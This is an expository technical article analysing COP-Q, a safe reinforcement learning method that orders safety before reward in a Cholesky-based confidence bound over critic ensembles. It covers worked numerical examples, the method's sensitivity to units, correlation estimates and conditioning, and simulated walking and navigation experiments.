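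Unlike the other roots, the Cholesky root depends on the order of the variables. Kessy and colleagues note that the method implicitly assumes such an order, which is useful for measurements taken over time, for instance. When they whitened four measurements of 150 iris flowers, the Cholesky version left one measurement perfectly correlated with its transformed counterpart. The correlations for the other three were 0.38, 0.89 and 0.27, whereas the version they prefer for staying close to the original measurements gave between 0.68 and 0.96 for all four. They recommend other versions for general use, but a safety-first method needs to preserve one variable completely, even if that means preserving the rest less well.

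### The Cholesky factor with safety first

The Cholesky factor $L$ is the root with zeros above the diagonal and positive numbers on it. These two requirements make it unique. For two values, write

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} a & 0 \\ b & d \end{pmatrix}, \qquad LL^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} a^2 & ab \\ ab & b^2 + d^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Matching the entries to $\Sigma$ one by one gives $a = \sigma_c$, then $b = \rho\sigma_r$, and finally $d = \sigma_r\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$:

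$$L = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_c & 0 \\ \rho\,\sigma_r & \sigma_r\sqrt{1-\rho^2} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ -2.4 & 3.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The zero in the top row keeps the uncertainty in reward out of the safety estimate. The bottom row splits the error in reward into a part that moves with the error in safety (−2.4) and a remainder unrelated to it (3.2). Putting $L$ into the general bound gives the ordered bound,

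$$Q_c^{\text{low}} = \mu_c - \beta w_c\sigma_c,$$

$$Q_r^{\text{low}} = \mu_r - \beta\sigma_r\left(\rho\, w_c + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; w_r\right).$$

In the example, the safety margin is $2 \times 0.71 = 1.41$. The reward bound already assumes that safety is worse than its mean estimate. Because the correlation is negative, this raises the expected reward by $2.4 \times 0.71 = 1.70$. The part of the reward uncertainty unrelated to safety lowers the reward by $3.2 \times 0.71 = 2.26$. The net reward margin is 0.57, and the bound is about $(8.59,\, 19.43)$.

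Reversing the order leaves the critics, the weights and $\beta$ unchanged. With reward first, the factor is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ -1.2 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the reward margin is $4 \times 0.71 = 2.83$ and the safety margin is $(-1.2 + 1.6) \times 0.71 = 0.28$. The order alone cuts the safety margin from 1.41 to 0.28, a fifth of its former size. This is how COP-Q puts safety first in its estimates.

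#### How the correlation changes the reward margin

With safety first, the safety bound stays at 8.59 whatever the correlation. The reward bound moves a good deal:

| Correlation | Reward margin | Reward bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.96 | 16.04 |
| 0 | 2.83 | 17.17 |
| −0.41 | 1.42 | 18.58 |
| −0.6 | 0.57 | 19.43 |
| −0.71 | 0 | 20.00 |
| −0.9 | −1.31 | 21.31 |

A positive correlation makes the reward estimate more cautious, because a stride that is less safe than expected is then likely to be less rewarding too. When the correlation is below about −0.71, the margin is negative and the "bound" on reward lies above the critics' mean. This is coherent as a joint scenario, since a stride with very low safety would then probably have a high reward, but it does not protect against selection bias, because it raises a reward estimate that may already be too high. None of the measured averages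 is that negative, but an average over training can include individual actions with much stronger correlations.

#### Comparing the three bounds fairly

| Bound | Safety | Reward | Sum | Distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 8.00 | 16.00 | 24.00 | 2.24 |
| Lowest weighted sum | 10.25 | 16.53 | 26.78 | 1 |
| Ordered (COP-Q) | 8.59 | 19.43 | 28.02 | 1 |

At the same $\beta$, the ordered bound is less cautious about safety than separate bounds, because it multiplies the safety margin by the weight of 0.71. Li and colleagues describe COP-Q as preserving conservatism on safety, which is true in that the correlation cannot reduce the safety margin, but the margin is still smaller than with separate bounds. Raising its $\beta$ to 1.41 removes this difference and gives an ordered bound of $(8,\, 19.2)$, compared with $(8,\, 16)$ for separate bounds. The method's gain in this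 example is that the reward margin falls from 4 to 0.8 for the same safety margin.

The ordered bound also lowers the sum the least of the three, by 1.98, or about 0.6 of the sum's standard deviation. Under hard safety, the actor's choice depends only on this sum, so COP-Q corrects for overestimation in the policy update less than the lowest weighted sum does. The split between safety and reward matters in the learning targets, because each critic output is trained on its own value. With the lowest weighted sum, the safety value used in the targets would be above the critics' mean, whereas with the ordered bound it is below.

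### The algorithm

COP-Q replaces the separate reward and safety ensembles with critics that each output both values. Computing the covariance between reward and safety estimates requires these pairs. If five networks estimated reward and five others estimated safety, there would be no basis for matching each reward estimate with a particular safety estimate.

The method needs at least $N + 1$ critics for $N$ objectives, so safety and reward require at least three. The critics' deviations from their mean add up to zero, so $M$ critics provide at most $M - 1$ independent directions of disagreement. Two critics provide only one, and their correlation is +1 or −1 unless they agree exactly on one of the values. If they estimate $(12, 16)$ and $(8, 24)$, for example, the correlation is −1, the ellipse collapses to a line, and the lower right entry of $L$ is zero. The ordered bound on reward would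 then be 22.83, which is above the mean of 20.

Each round of training goes as follows.

1. The algorithm draws a batch of stored transitions and samples a next action $a'$ from the current policy for each next state $s'$.
2. Slowly updated copies of the critics each estimate the pair $(Q_c, Q_r)$ for $(s', a')$. From these pairs the algorithm computes the mean and the covariance, dividing by the number of critics.
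3. It computes the Cholesky factor with safety first and forms $Q^{\text{low}} = \mu - \beta L w$.
4. It uses this bound in the learning target for both outputs and moves every critic towards it:

$$\begin{pmatrix} y_c \\ y_r \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} c \\ r \end{pmatrix} + \gamma\, Q^{\text{low}}(s', a').$$

5. For the policy update, it computes the bound again for actions that the current policy proposes in the stored states, and adjusts the actor to raise the weighted sum of the two bounds.
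6. Under soft safety, it also updates the Lagrange multiplier.

The equation in step 4 leaves out soft actor-critic's bonus for randomness. With two objectives, the extra computation is small because the factor has only three entries per action. COP-Q can fit into an existing actor-critic program with changes to the critics' outputs, the learning target and the actor's objective.

#### Weights for hard and soft safety

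Under hard safety the actor maximises the plain sum of survival and reward, so the weights are $(1, 1)$. Under soft safety it maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, so they are $(-\lambda, 1)$. COP-Q scales both to length 1 before computing the bound:

$$w = \frac{(1,\,1)}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad w = \frac{(-\lambda,\,1)}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}}.$$

Without the scaling, the distance from the mean would grow with the weights, and $\beta$ would no longer set it.

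The minus sign turns the lower bound into an upper bound for cost. It also reverses the meaning of the correlation, so the reward margin now shrinks when reward and cost are positively correlated, as they are when faster gaits have higher costs. Suppose the critics estimate a gait's cost at 4 with a standard deviation of 1 and its reward at 20 with a standard deviation of 4, and the correlation is 0.6. At $\beta = 1$, the bounds depend on the multiplier as follows.

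| Multiplier $\lambda$ | Cost bound | Reward bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 16.80 |
| 1 | 4.71 | 19.43 |
| 2 | 4.89 | 20.72 |
| 5 | 4.98 | 21.73 |

COP-Q's cost estimate has no margin when the multiplier is zero. The margin approaches a full standard deviation as the multiplier rises, which happens after the estimated cost has exceeded the limit, so the margin is small while the policy seems safe. CAL uses a margin of $k$ standard deviations regardless of the multiplier.

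The reward bound moves in the opposite direction and rises above the critics' mean once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.33. The actor's objective then weights a unit of cost more than a unit of reward, so an optimistic reward estimate does less harm than it would at a low $\lambda$. It can still lead the policy towards a fast gait whose reward the critics overestimate, and this effect is strongest where the reward is most uncertain.

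### One value, and more than two

With a single objective, the weight is 1, the covariance matrix is just $\sigma^2$, and its positive root is $\sigma$. The ordered bound becomes

$$Q^{\text{low}} = \mu - \beta\sigma,$$

the ordinary lower confidence bound, which for two critics and $\beta = 1$ is the minimum used in clipped double Q-learning.

The Cholesky factor extends to more objectives in the same way. If a robot must avoid falls first, avoid damage to its motors second and walk fast third, the margin for falls depends only on the critics' disagreement about falls. The margin for motor damage also accounts for its correlation with falls, and the margin for speed accounts for its correlation with both. Because each objective adds a row to $L$ without changing the rows above it, the engineer must rank every objective, even those that seem equally important.

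With more than two objectives, the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid, and a fixed $\beta$ covers a smaller share of the distribution as the number of objectives grows. The radius therefore has to increase to contain 95% of a normal distribution. The last two columns give the margin on the top objective, in units of its standard deviation, when all the weights are equal.

| Objectives | Radius for 95% | Top margin at $\beta = 1$ | Top margin at the 95% radius |
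|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 0.71 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.61 |

Adding an objective therefore reduces the margin on safety, even though the new objective ranks below it. The weight vector has a fixed length, so each objective gets a smaller share of it regardless of the correlations. Enlarging the ellipsoid to keep 95% coverage recovers most of the loss. To keep the two-objective safety margin after adding a third objective, an engineer would have to multiply $\beta$ by about 1.22, which also scales up the margins on the other two objectives.

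## What the ordered bound assumes

According to Li, Zanger and colleagues, COP-Q stays conservative about safety while removing excessive conservatism about reward. The safety claim depends on the size of the safety margin, and the reward claim depends on how well a correlation can be estimated from a few critics. Figures below without a named source are calculated from the formula for the bound and the normal distribution, not measured on COP-Q.

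### How much caution beta provides

With equal weights, the ordered bound on safety is $0.71\beta$ standard deviations below the critics' mean, compared with $\beta$ for a separate bound. If the critics' estimates are jointly normal, the share of pairs inside the ellipse is $1 - e^{-\beta^2/2}$. The last two columns give the share of safety estimates below the bound.

| $\beta$ | Inside the ellipse | Safety margin | Below the ordered bound | Below a separate bound |
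|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 0.35 | 36% | 31% |
| 1 | 39% | 0.71 | 24% | 16% |
| 2 | 86% | 1.41 | 8% | 2% |

Li, Zanger and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 for the walking robots and 0.5 for navigation. For the walking robots, about a quarter of the critics' own distribution therefore lies below COP-Q's cautious estimate. The navigation tasks use soft safety, so their margin grows with the multiplier, but even the largest margin leaves 31% of the cost estimates above the bound.

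A small ensemble reduces the safety margin further because the spread among three critics is usually smaller than that of the distribution they come from. Their standard deviation, calculated by dividing by the number of critics, averages only 0.72 of the true one. Combined with the earlier reduction, this makes the margin at $\beta = 1$ about 0.51 true standard deviations. With ten critics, the margin is 0.65.

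These figures are for a single application of the bound. COP-Q also uses the bound in the learning target, where margins accumulate, so the total caution can be substantial even when $\beta$ looks small. If safety had a spread of 0.1 at every step, the margin of 0.071 would add up to about 7 at $\gamma = 0.99$, where the largest possible survival value is 100.

The margin offsets part of the selection bias, but it doesn't guarantee that an action is safe, because it may not cover an error that all the critics share. The stride from the earlier example has a mean safety of 10 and a lower bound of 8.59. If its true value is 7, the bound is still too high, and $\beta$ would have to exceed 2.1 to cover the error.

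### A margin that depends on the units

The safety margin also depends on the scale the engineer chooses for the survival reward. Multiplying that reward by 10 and its weight by 0.1 leaves the policy's objective unchanged. But COP-Q scales the weights $(0.1, 1)$ to length 1, which gives safety a weight of 0.10 and cuts its margin from 0.71 to 0.10 standard deviations. Raising $\beta$ to 7.1 would restore the safety margin, but would also raise the reward margin to about 7 standard deviations when the two values are uncorrelated.

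The same thing happens under soft safety, through the multiplier. If each step above the speed threshold in Safe Velocity cost 10 instead of 1 and the limit were 50 instead of 5, the task would be the same, but a multiplier of 0.1 would have the effect that a multiplier of 1 has with the original costs. The cost margin would again shrink from 0.71 to 0.10 standard deviations.

The bound that minimises the weighted sum does not have this problem, because its point on the ellipse stays the same when the weights are rescaled to match the units. However, it can put the safety estimate above the critics' mean, which the ordered bound never does when safety has a positive weight, so it is hardly a better choice for a safety-first method. But an engineer who uses the ordered bound with $\beta$ from a published experiment should also use that experiment's units of cost and reward.

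### When uncertainty raises the score

When the correlation is below −0.71, the reward bound lies above the critics' mean, so more uncertainty about reward makes an action look better. For example, at a correlation of −0.9, increasing the stride's reward spread from 4 to 8 would raise its reward bound from 21.3 to 22.6.

The total can also become optimistic. With the wider spread, the safety bound of 8.59 and the reward bound of 22.6 add up to 31.2, although the critics' mean total is only 30. Under hard safety the actor is trained on this total alone, so it would be steered toward the stride over one whose total is known to be 31. Methods that explore optimistically do so deliberately, to gather data on uncertain actions, but in COP-Q the optimism is a side effect and also enters the learning target.

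If the algorithm had the true correlations, this would rarely matter in the hard-safety tasks, where the strongest average correlation was −0.41. But it has to estimate them separately for each action, from very few numbers.

### A correlation from three critics

Suppose that $n$ critics are independent, their estimates are normally distributed, and the true correlation between safety and reward is zero. The sample correlation $r$ then has a density proportional to

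$$(1 - r^2)^{(n-4)/2}.$$

With three critics the exponent is $-1/2$, and the density is highest near −1 and +1. The chance that $r$ falls below $-1/\sqrt{2} \approx -0.71$ is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{\sqrt 2} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

With the smallest ensemble COP-Q allows, the reward "bound" would be above the mean for a quarter of all actions, even though the two errors were unrelated. If their true correlation were −0.41, the share would be about 43%.

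| Critics | Chance that $r$ is below −0.71 | Average reward margin at $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 0.45 |
| 5 | 9% | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.66 |
| Correlation known to be 0 | 0% | 0.71 |

The last column is in units of the critics' measured standard deviation of reward. Noise in the correlation lowers the reward margin on average. Since $r$ is too high as often as it is too low, its errors cancel over many actions in the term $\rho w_c$. They don't cancel in the other term, which contains $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, because the square root is largest at $\rho = 0$ and falls in both directions. COP-Q may therefore remove some conservatism that it should keep.

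Real critics' estimates are neither independent nor exactly normal, so these percentages are only a guide. An accidental correlation may also last longer than the calculation suggests, because the same few networks evaluate neighbouring states. If they happen to disagree in opposite directions about one stride, they will probably do so about similar strides. An engineer could add critics, which takes more computation, or average the correlation over a batch of states, which would reduce the noise but also blur the local differences that the method is meant to use.

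The safety bound does not use the correlation, so a bad estimate of the correlation distorts only the reward bound. This distortion can still change which action the policy chooses.

### When the covariance matrix is ill-conditioned

Li, Zanger and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that COP-Q can become unreliable when the covariance matrix is ill-conditioned. The condition number $\kappa(\Sigma)$ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, or the squared ratio of the ellipse's long axis to its short one. A standard result in numerical linear algebra uses it to limit how far a small error $\Delta\Sigma$ in the covariance can change the Cholesky factor:

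$$\frac{\|\Delta L\|_F}{\|L\|_2} \;\lesssim\; \frac{\kappa(\Sigma)}{\sqrt 2}\,\frac{\|\Delta\Sigma\|_F}{\|\Sigma\|_2}.$$

The subscripts denote two ways of measuring the size of a matrix. For the stride in the example, $\kappa$ is about 7.6, so a 1% error in the covariance changes the factor by at most about 5.4%. With two values, the condition number can be large in two ways.

The first is a correlation close to −1 or +1, which makes the ellipse very thin. At −0.99, with the same spreads as before, $\kappa$ is about 312 and the part of the reward error unrelated to safety is 0.56. Moving the correlation to −0.98 raises that part by 41%, to 0.80, while the reward margin changes much less, from −2.40 to −2.21. Such matrices would be common with three critics, because even when the true correlation is zero, the sample correlation is beyond ±0.9 about 29% of the time.

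In the second case, the critics disagree far less about one value than about the other. Suppose the spread is 0.01 for safety and 4 for reward, and the two values are uncorrelated. Then $\kappa$ is 160,000. An error of 0.02 in the covariance is tiny beside the reward variance of 16, but it corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. Depending on the error's sign, the reward margin becomes 3.86 or 1.04 instead of 2.83. A binary survival signal can cause this, because critics that have seen few falls all predict nearly the same survival value. COP-Q was unstable on some robots when Li, Zanger and colleagues tested it with such a signal.

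The condition number overstates part of the danger. *On the Perturbation of LU and Cholesky Factors*, a technical note that builds on work by Chang and Paige, reports their finding that the usual error bounds for Cholesky factors can be systematically too high. In COP-Q, a program could divide each value by its own spread, compute the factor, and scale the result back. The bound would be the same, but the condition number would depend only on the correlation:

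$$\kappa = \frac{1+|\rho|}{1-|\rho|}.$$

This is 1 for uncorrelated values, no matter how much their spreads differ. But rescaling does not correct a wrong covariance. If the critics' safety estimates are within 0.01 of each other, the remaining differences may come from the randomness of training, and a correlation computed from them means little. Such close estimates also leave a safety margin of only 0.007, whether the robot is safe or the training data just contains no falls.

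The ordered bound always lies on the ellipse, so with equal weights and $\beta = 1$, the reward margin stays between −0.71 and +1 standard deviations. An ill-conditioned matrix can make the margin jump around within that range during training, but it cannot make the estimate diverge.

One common repair adds a small constant to both variances, which pulls the correlation towards zero. If the constant equals the safety variance and the reward variance is much larger, a correlation of −0.6 becomes −0.42. With a reward spread of 4, the reward margin then rises from 0.57 to 1.36, which errs on the side of caution.

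The other repair is pivoting, which changes the order of the variables. *Perturbation Analysis of Some Matrix Factorizations* (Chang, 1997) shows that standard pivoting makes the Cholesky factor significantly less sensitive to errors. But standard pivoting starts with the variable that has the largest variance, which in the example is reward, so a numerical library that used it would cut the safety margin from 1.41 to 0.28. COP-Q orders the variables by priority, so the order has to stay fixed even when another would be more stable.

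### The cost margin before a violation

Under soft safety, COP-Q's cost margin in standard deviations is

$$\frac{\beta\lambda}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}},$$

so it vanishes at $\lambda = 0$. There is a partial defence of this: the actor then ignores cost and does not seek out underestimates, so there is less bias to correct.

The defence doesn't account for the multiplier, which also depends on a good cost estimate. In the earlier example with a true cost of 5.2 and a limit of 5, CAL's fixed margin raised the estimate from 4.8 to 5.3, so the multiplier rose as it should. With COP-Q's bound at $\lambda = 0$, the estimate would stay at 4.8. Such an underestimate can come from the actor's choices, but it can also arise because costs are rare, as Wu and colleagues suggested for PointButton2.

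At $\beta = 1$, COP-Q's margin matches CAL's usual half standard deviation only once the multiplier exceeds 0.58. At $\beta = 0.5$, the setting for navigation, it never quite reaches that size. If COP-Q earns more reward than CAL in navigation, a smaller cost margin could be part of the reason, apart from any benefit of the covariance. The comparison is not exact, because COP-Q's margin accumulates in the learning target and CAL's normally does not.

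That accumulation could also make the multiplier $\lambda$ less steady. With a cost spread of 0.1 at every step and $\beta = 1$, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 2 would eventually add about 8.9 to the cost estimate. If the multiplier responds to that estimate, a rise in $\lambda$ increases the estimated cost, which raises $\lambda$ further. The policy's slower, safer behaviour works against this loop, and the quadratic penalty may dampen it. A simple precaution would be to set a minimum weight on cost inside the bound, so some margin remains even when the multiplier is zero.

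### Which sign of the correlation helps

Li, Zanger and colleagues expect COP-Q to help most when reward and safety are negatively correlated. For hard safety, this follows from the formula because survival is a reward and higher is better. For soft safety, it depends on whether "safety" means the cost or its negative.

If $\rho$ is the correlation between reward and cost, the weights are proportional to $(-\lambda, 1)$ and the reward margin is

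$$\beta\sigma_r\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2} - \lambda\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}}.$$

A positive $\rho$ reduces this margin, which is the opposite of its effect in the hard-safety case. A moderately negative $\rho$ increases the margin, up to $\beta\sigma_r$ at $\rho = -\lambda/\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}$.

The reported correlations for soft safety are mostly negative, and the correlation for the humanoid in Safe Velocity is −0.39. At $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, this gives a reward margin of 0.38 standard deviations if the correlation uses negated cost, and 0.93 if it uses cost itself. Only the first reading supports the explanation that COP-Q does better on the humanoid because it relaxes the reward margin, since the margin under the second is almost as large as it would be with a separate bound.

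The first reading fits the task better. A critic that overestimates the robot's speed should overestimate both its reward and its cost, so reward and negated cost should be negatively correlated. But Li, Kooij and Spaan define cost as a non-negative number in their closely related work on COX-Q, and a weight of $-\lambda$ also fits a cost rather than a negated cost. It remains unclear which convention the reported soft-safety correlations follow.

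The algorithm works equally well with cost or negated cost, as long as the weight changes sign with the value. The weights are $(-\lambda, 1)$ for cost and $(\lambda, 1)$ for negated cost. Mixing the conventions would be a serious error, because a program that stored negated cost but kept the weight $-\lambda$ would shift the safety estimate towards the better outcome, making the bound optimistic about safety. Anyone who builds on the released code should check both signs before interpreting the correlations.

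### Priority in the estimate and in the choice

Even with a perfect covariance and the right signs, safety comes first only in the order of estimation. Under hard safety the policy still maximises the plain sum of the two bounds. Consider two strides:

| Stride | Safety bound | Reward bound | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 8.6 | 19.4 | 28.0 |
| Steadier | 9.5 | 17.0 | 26.5 |

The policy chooses the faster stride because 2.4 extra units of reward outweigh 0.9 units of safety. A lexicographic rule would choose the steadier stride unless its tolerance were at least 0.9. With these bounds held fixed, a weighted sum would choose the steadier stride only if a unit of safety were weighted as worth more than about 2.7 units of reward.

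Putting safety first in the factor can help the less safe stride. The faster stride from the running example, which is the less safe one, has a sum of 28.02 under the safety-first order. With reward first, its safety margin would be much smaller, but its reward margin would be so much larger that the sum would be only 26.89. A familiar stride with a certain total of 27.5 would lose to it under the safety-first order and win under the reward-first order. With equal weights, the safety-first order gives the higher sum whenever the correlation is negative and reward is more uncertain than safety.

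Under hard safety, the order therefore protects safety mainly through the learning targets. Under soft safety, the cost limit gives safety priority when the agent chooses an action. An engineer who wants safety to come first in each choice could apply a separate rule to the ordered bounds that discards every action whose safety bound is below a threshold, then picks the remaining action with the highest reward bound. With a threshold of 9, the agent would take the steadier stride.

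## Experiments with COP-Q

Li, Zanger and colleagues tested COP-Q in simulation on twelve combinations of robot and task. In the clearest result, a humanoid robot fell in about 3% of its test episodes with COP-Q and in more than 90% with each of three alternatives. The experiments don't show how much of this improvement comes from the covariance between safety and reward, because several other things changed along with it.

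### The tasks and settings

| | Walking, hard safety | Walking, speed limit | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Brax | Brax | Safety-Gymnasium |
| Robots | Hopper, walker2d, ant, humanoid | The same four | Point and Car |
| Unsafe event | A fall, which ends the episode | A step above the speed threshold | Contact with a hazard |
| Random seeds | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| $\beta$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

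The hopper has one leg, the walker2d has two, and the ant has four. The humanoid is the hardest to control and takes 17 joint commands at each step, while the hopper takes 3.

In navigation, each robot attempts two tasks. In Goal2, it must reach a marked position without entering pitfalls or moving fragile vases. In Button2, it must reach the correct one of four buttons while avoiding pitfalls and moving obstacles. The Point robot can turn on the spot, but the Car must steer by coordinating two driven wheels. Each episode lasts 400 steps and has a cost limit of 10.

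Small critic errors matter a great deal in navigation. For their earlier algorithm COX-Q, Li, Kooij and Spaan ran similar tasks and converted the limit for an episode of $T$ steps into a limit on the critic's discounted estimate:

$$d = d_{\text{episode}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{T(1-\gamma)}.$$

With $T = 400$ and the paper's discount of 0.975, a cost limit of 10 per episode becomes a limit of 1.0 for the critic. An estimate that is 0.2 too low then corresponds to two extra units of cost per episode.

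In the COP-Q experiments, all the off-policy methods used the same training settings and made one update per step of new experience. They differed only in the learning target and the actor's objective. This makes the comparison cleaner than one between separately tuned programs, but some methods ran outside the settings their designers chose.

### Falls in the walking tasks

For hard safety, Li, Zanger and colleagues compared COP-Q with three versions of double Q-learning. The independent version has two critics for safety and two for reward, and takes the smaller estimate from each pair. The conservative version has two critics that each predict both safety and reward, and takes the smaller estimate for each value. The scalarization version uses the same joint critics but takes both values from whichever critic predicts the lower sum.

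After training, they ran each final policy for 1,000 test episodes and counted the falls. The table gives the mean and standard deviation.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 19 ± 14 | 88 ± 31 | 21 ± 12 | 970 ± 11 |
| Independent | 16 ± 9 | 19 ± 10 | 22 ± 7 | 912 ± 83 |
| Scalarization | 253 ± 227 | 62 ± 19 | 31 ± 16 | 968 ± 25 |
| COP-Q | 7 ± 6 | 13 ± 6 | 23 ± 13 | 31 ± 22 |

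The difference on the humanoid is far too large to be chance. If the risk of falling were the same at every step, COP-Q's humanoid would fall about once in 32,000 steps, and the independent version's about once in 410. But a humanoid that falls in nine episodes out of ten has not learned to walk. The result therefore shows that COP-Q learned a difficult gait within a training budget too small for the other three methods. This leaves open whether COP-Q would still be safer if the others trained longer and learned to walk too.

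On the other robots, every method learned to stay upright in most episodes, so the comparison is closer to one between fully trained policies. COP-Q had 9 fewer falls than the independent version on the hopper and 6 fewer on the walker2d. If the standard deviations describe the spread over the ten seeds, these differences are about 2.6 and 1.6 standard errors. The hopper result is fairly good evidence of an improvement, but the walker2d result could easily be due to chance. On the ant, COP-Q does not clearly differ from the two versions with separate bounds. Li, Zanger and colleagues attribute this to the ant's four legs, which make it stable under any method.

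Scalarization did badly on the hopper, averaging 253 falls with a standard deviation almost as large, so some training runs must have produced much worse policies than others. It had learned quickly on this robot and on the walker2d, so its falls are a tradeoff for speed rather than a sign of too little training. This supports the argument against bounding only the sum of the two values.

The number of falls in walker2d also depended heavily on the design of the critics. The conservative and independent versions both take the smaller estimate of each value, but the conservative version, which uses joint critics, fell 88 times, while the independent version, which uses separate critics, fell 19 times. COP-Q also uses joint critics but fell 13 times, so it avoided whatever harmed the conservative version.

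All these figures are for the final policy. The count of test falls excludes falls during training, which would also matter for a physical robot.

### Walking under a speed limit

Li, Zanger and colleagues compared COP-Q with three other off-policy methods on the speed-limit tasks: SACLag, SACLag-UCB and CAL. SACLag is soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier and a single cost critic, and SACLag-UCB adds a conservative cost estimate.

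There were also four on-policy methods. RCPO and CUP have already appeared in other comparisons. PPOSaute gives the agent its remaining safety budget as an extra input, and TRPOPID limits the size of each policy update and adjusts the multiplier with a feedback controller.

SACLag exceeded the cost limit on the hopper, the walker2d and the ant. SACLag-UCB and CAL produced safer policies but learned more slowly, especially on the hopper and the humanoid. COP-Q earned more reward than either, and its cost settled below or near the limit. It was about as safe as the on-policy methods and needed less data.

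SACLag stayed within the limit only on the humanoid, perhaps just because that robot walked too slowly to reach it. When Li, Kooij and Spaan ran the speed-limit tasks for COX-Q, none of the competing methods trained a humanoid to walk fast enough to reach the limit. If the same happened in the COP-Q experiments, the humanoid curves for those methods show how quickly they learned to walk, but are weak evidence of how well they stay within a limit.

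### Navigation

The differences in reward were larger in navigation. SACLag-UCB and CAL ended with almost no cost but much lower returns than COP-Q, whose cost stayed below the limit of 10. Any cost below the limit is equally acceptable under the constraint, so COP-Q did better by that standard. Someone who wanted the lowest possible cost might still prefer SACLag-UCB or CAL. However, a robot can also avoid hazards by hardly moving, and the low returns suggest that robots trained with these two methods often failed to reach their goals.

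CAL's poor result conflicts with earlier evidence. Wu and colleagues reported that CAL matched the reward of the best on-policy methods in tests that included navigation tasks such as PointButton2. They also found that its training cost approached the limit over time, whereas in the COP-Q experiments it settled near zero.

One difference is that Li, Zanger and colleagues cut the number of updates per step of experience from about 20 to one. Li, Kooij and Spaan had made the same cut for COX-Q, explaining that frequent updates soon made CAL too cautious when costs were 0 or 1. They pointed out that Wu and colleagues had used the robot's speed as the cost in the walking tasks, which gives the critics a signal at every step. That explanation fits the walking tasks better than navigation, because costs in PointButton2 were already rare in Wu and colleagues' experiments. The COP-Q comparison is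 a fair test of the value estimates because every method gets the same number of updates, but it doesn't show how COP-Q compares with CAL at its best.

Li, Zanger and colleagues also compared COP-Q with ORAC on navigation tasks. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) introduced ORAC in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. It combines cautious cost estimates with optimistic exploration. COP-Q's return was comparable to ORAC's on PointButton2, CarGoal2 and CarButton2. This is a good result for a simpler method, since COP-Q has neither ORAC's optimistic exploration nor its critics that estimate the whole distribution of cost.

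However, McCarthy and colleagues had tested ORAC on the easier PointGoal1 and PointButton1, and trained it for 5 million steps. Li, Kooij and Spaan wrote their own version of ORAC for COX-Q because McCarthy and colleagues had not released their code. They used the recommended settings for navigation but found no settings that worked well for the speed-limit tasks. If the COP-Q experiments used the same version, COP-Q performed on par with a reimplementation of ORAC, on harder tasks than McCarthy and colleagues had chosen.

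The experiments don't compare COP-Q with COX-Q, although three of COP-Q's four developers also developed COX-Q and the COP-Q paper cites it. In the COX-Q paper's experiments, COX-Q matched or beat ORAC on navigation, with a marked advantage on CarButton2. This suggests that COX-Q might beat COP-Q on that task, but comparing results across two sets of experiments is unreliable.

### Does the correlation explain the gains?

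Li, Zanger and colleagues checked whether COP-Q gains most where errors in the safety and reward estimates tend to have opposite signs. For this, they averaged the correlation between the two estimates over early training, until COP-Q reached 80% of its highest return.

| Walking | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard safety | −0.13 | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.41 |
| Speed limit | −0.27 | 0.11 | 0.04 | −0.39 |

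| Navigation | PointGoal2 | PointButton2 | CarGoal2 | CarButton2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | −0.09 | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.25 |

The walking results fit the explanation quite well. Under the speed limit, the separately conservative methods fell behind most on the hopper and the humanoid, which have the two most negative correlations. Under hard safety, COP-Q had 97% fewer falls than the independent version on the humanoid, 56% fewer on the hopper, 32% fewer on the walker2d and slightly more on the ant. The more negative the correlation, the larger the reduction. This is suggestive at best, because four robots would match that order by chance once in 24 times, and the humanoid is also the hardest robot to control.

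However, COP-Q reduced the conservative version's falls on the walker2d from 88 to 13, a larger proportional reduction than on the hopper, although the walker2d's correlation is close to zero.

The navigation tasks fit the correlation explanation even less well. Li, Zanger and colleagues found that COP-Q's gains over SACLag-UCB and CAL were more pronounced in navigation than in the speed-limit tasks, yet no navigation task has a correlation as negative as that of the speed-limit hopper or humanoid. They suggest that navigation is more sensitive to errors in the value estimates. This is plausible, but it means that correlation alone cannot predict where COP-Q will help.

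The reason is that, under hard safety, the formula for the ordered bound gives COP-Q a smaller reward margin than a separate bound would, even at zero correlation. The table separates this reduction from the effect of the correlation. It uses the average correlations for hard safety and $\beta = 1$, and gives margins in standard deviations of reward.

| Robot | Separate bound | Ordered bound, zero correlation | Ordered bound, measured correlation | Share of the reduction due to correlation |
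|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 25% |
| Walker2d | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 15% |
| Ant | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 11% |
| Humanoid | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 55% |

On three of the four robots, most of the reduction would have happened without any covariance. The exception is the humanoid, where the correlation accounts for more than half of the reduction. These figures are rough because individual actions can have correlations far from the average.

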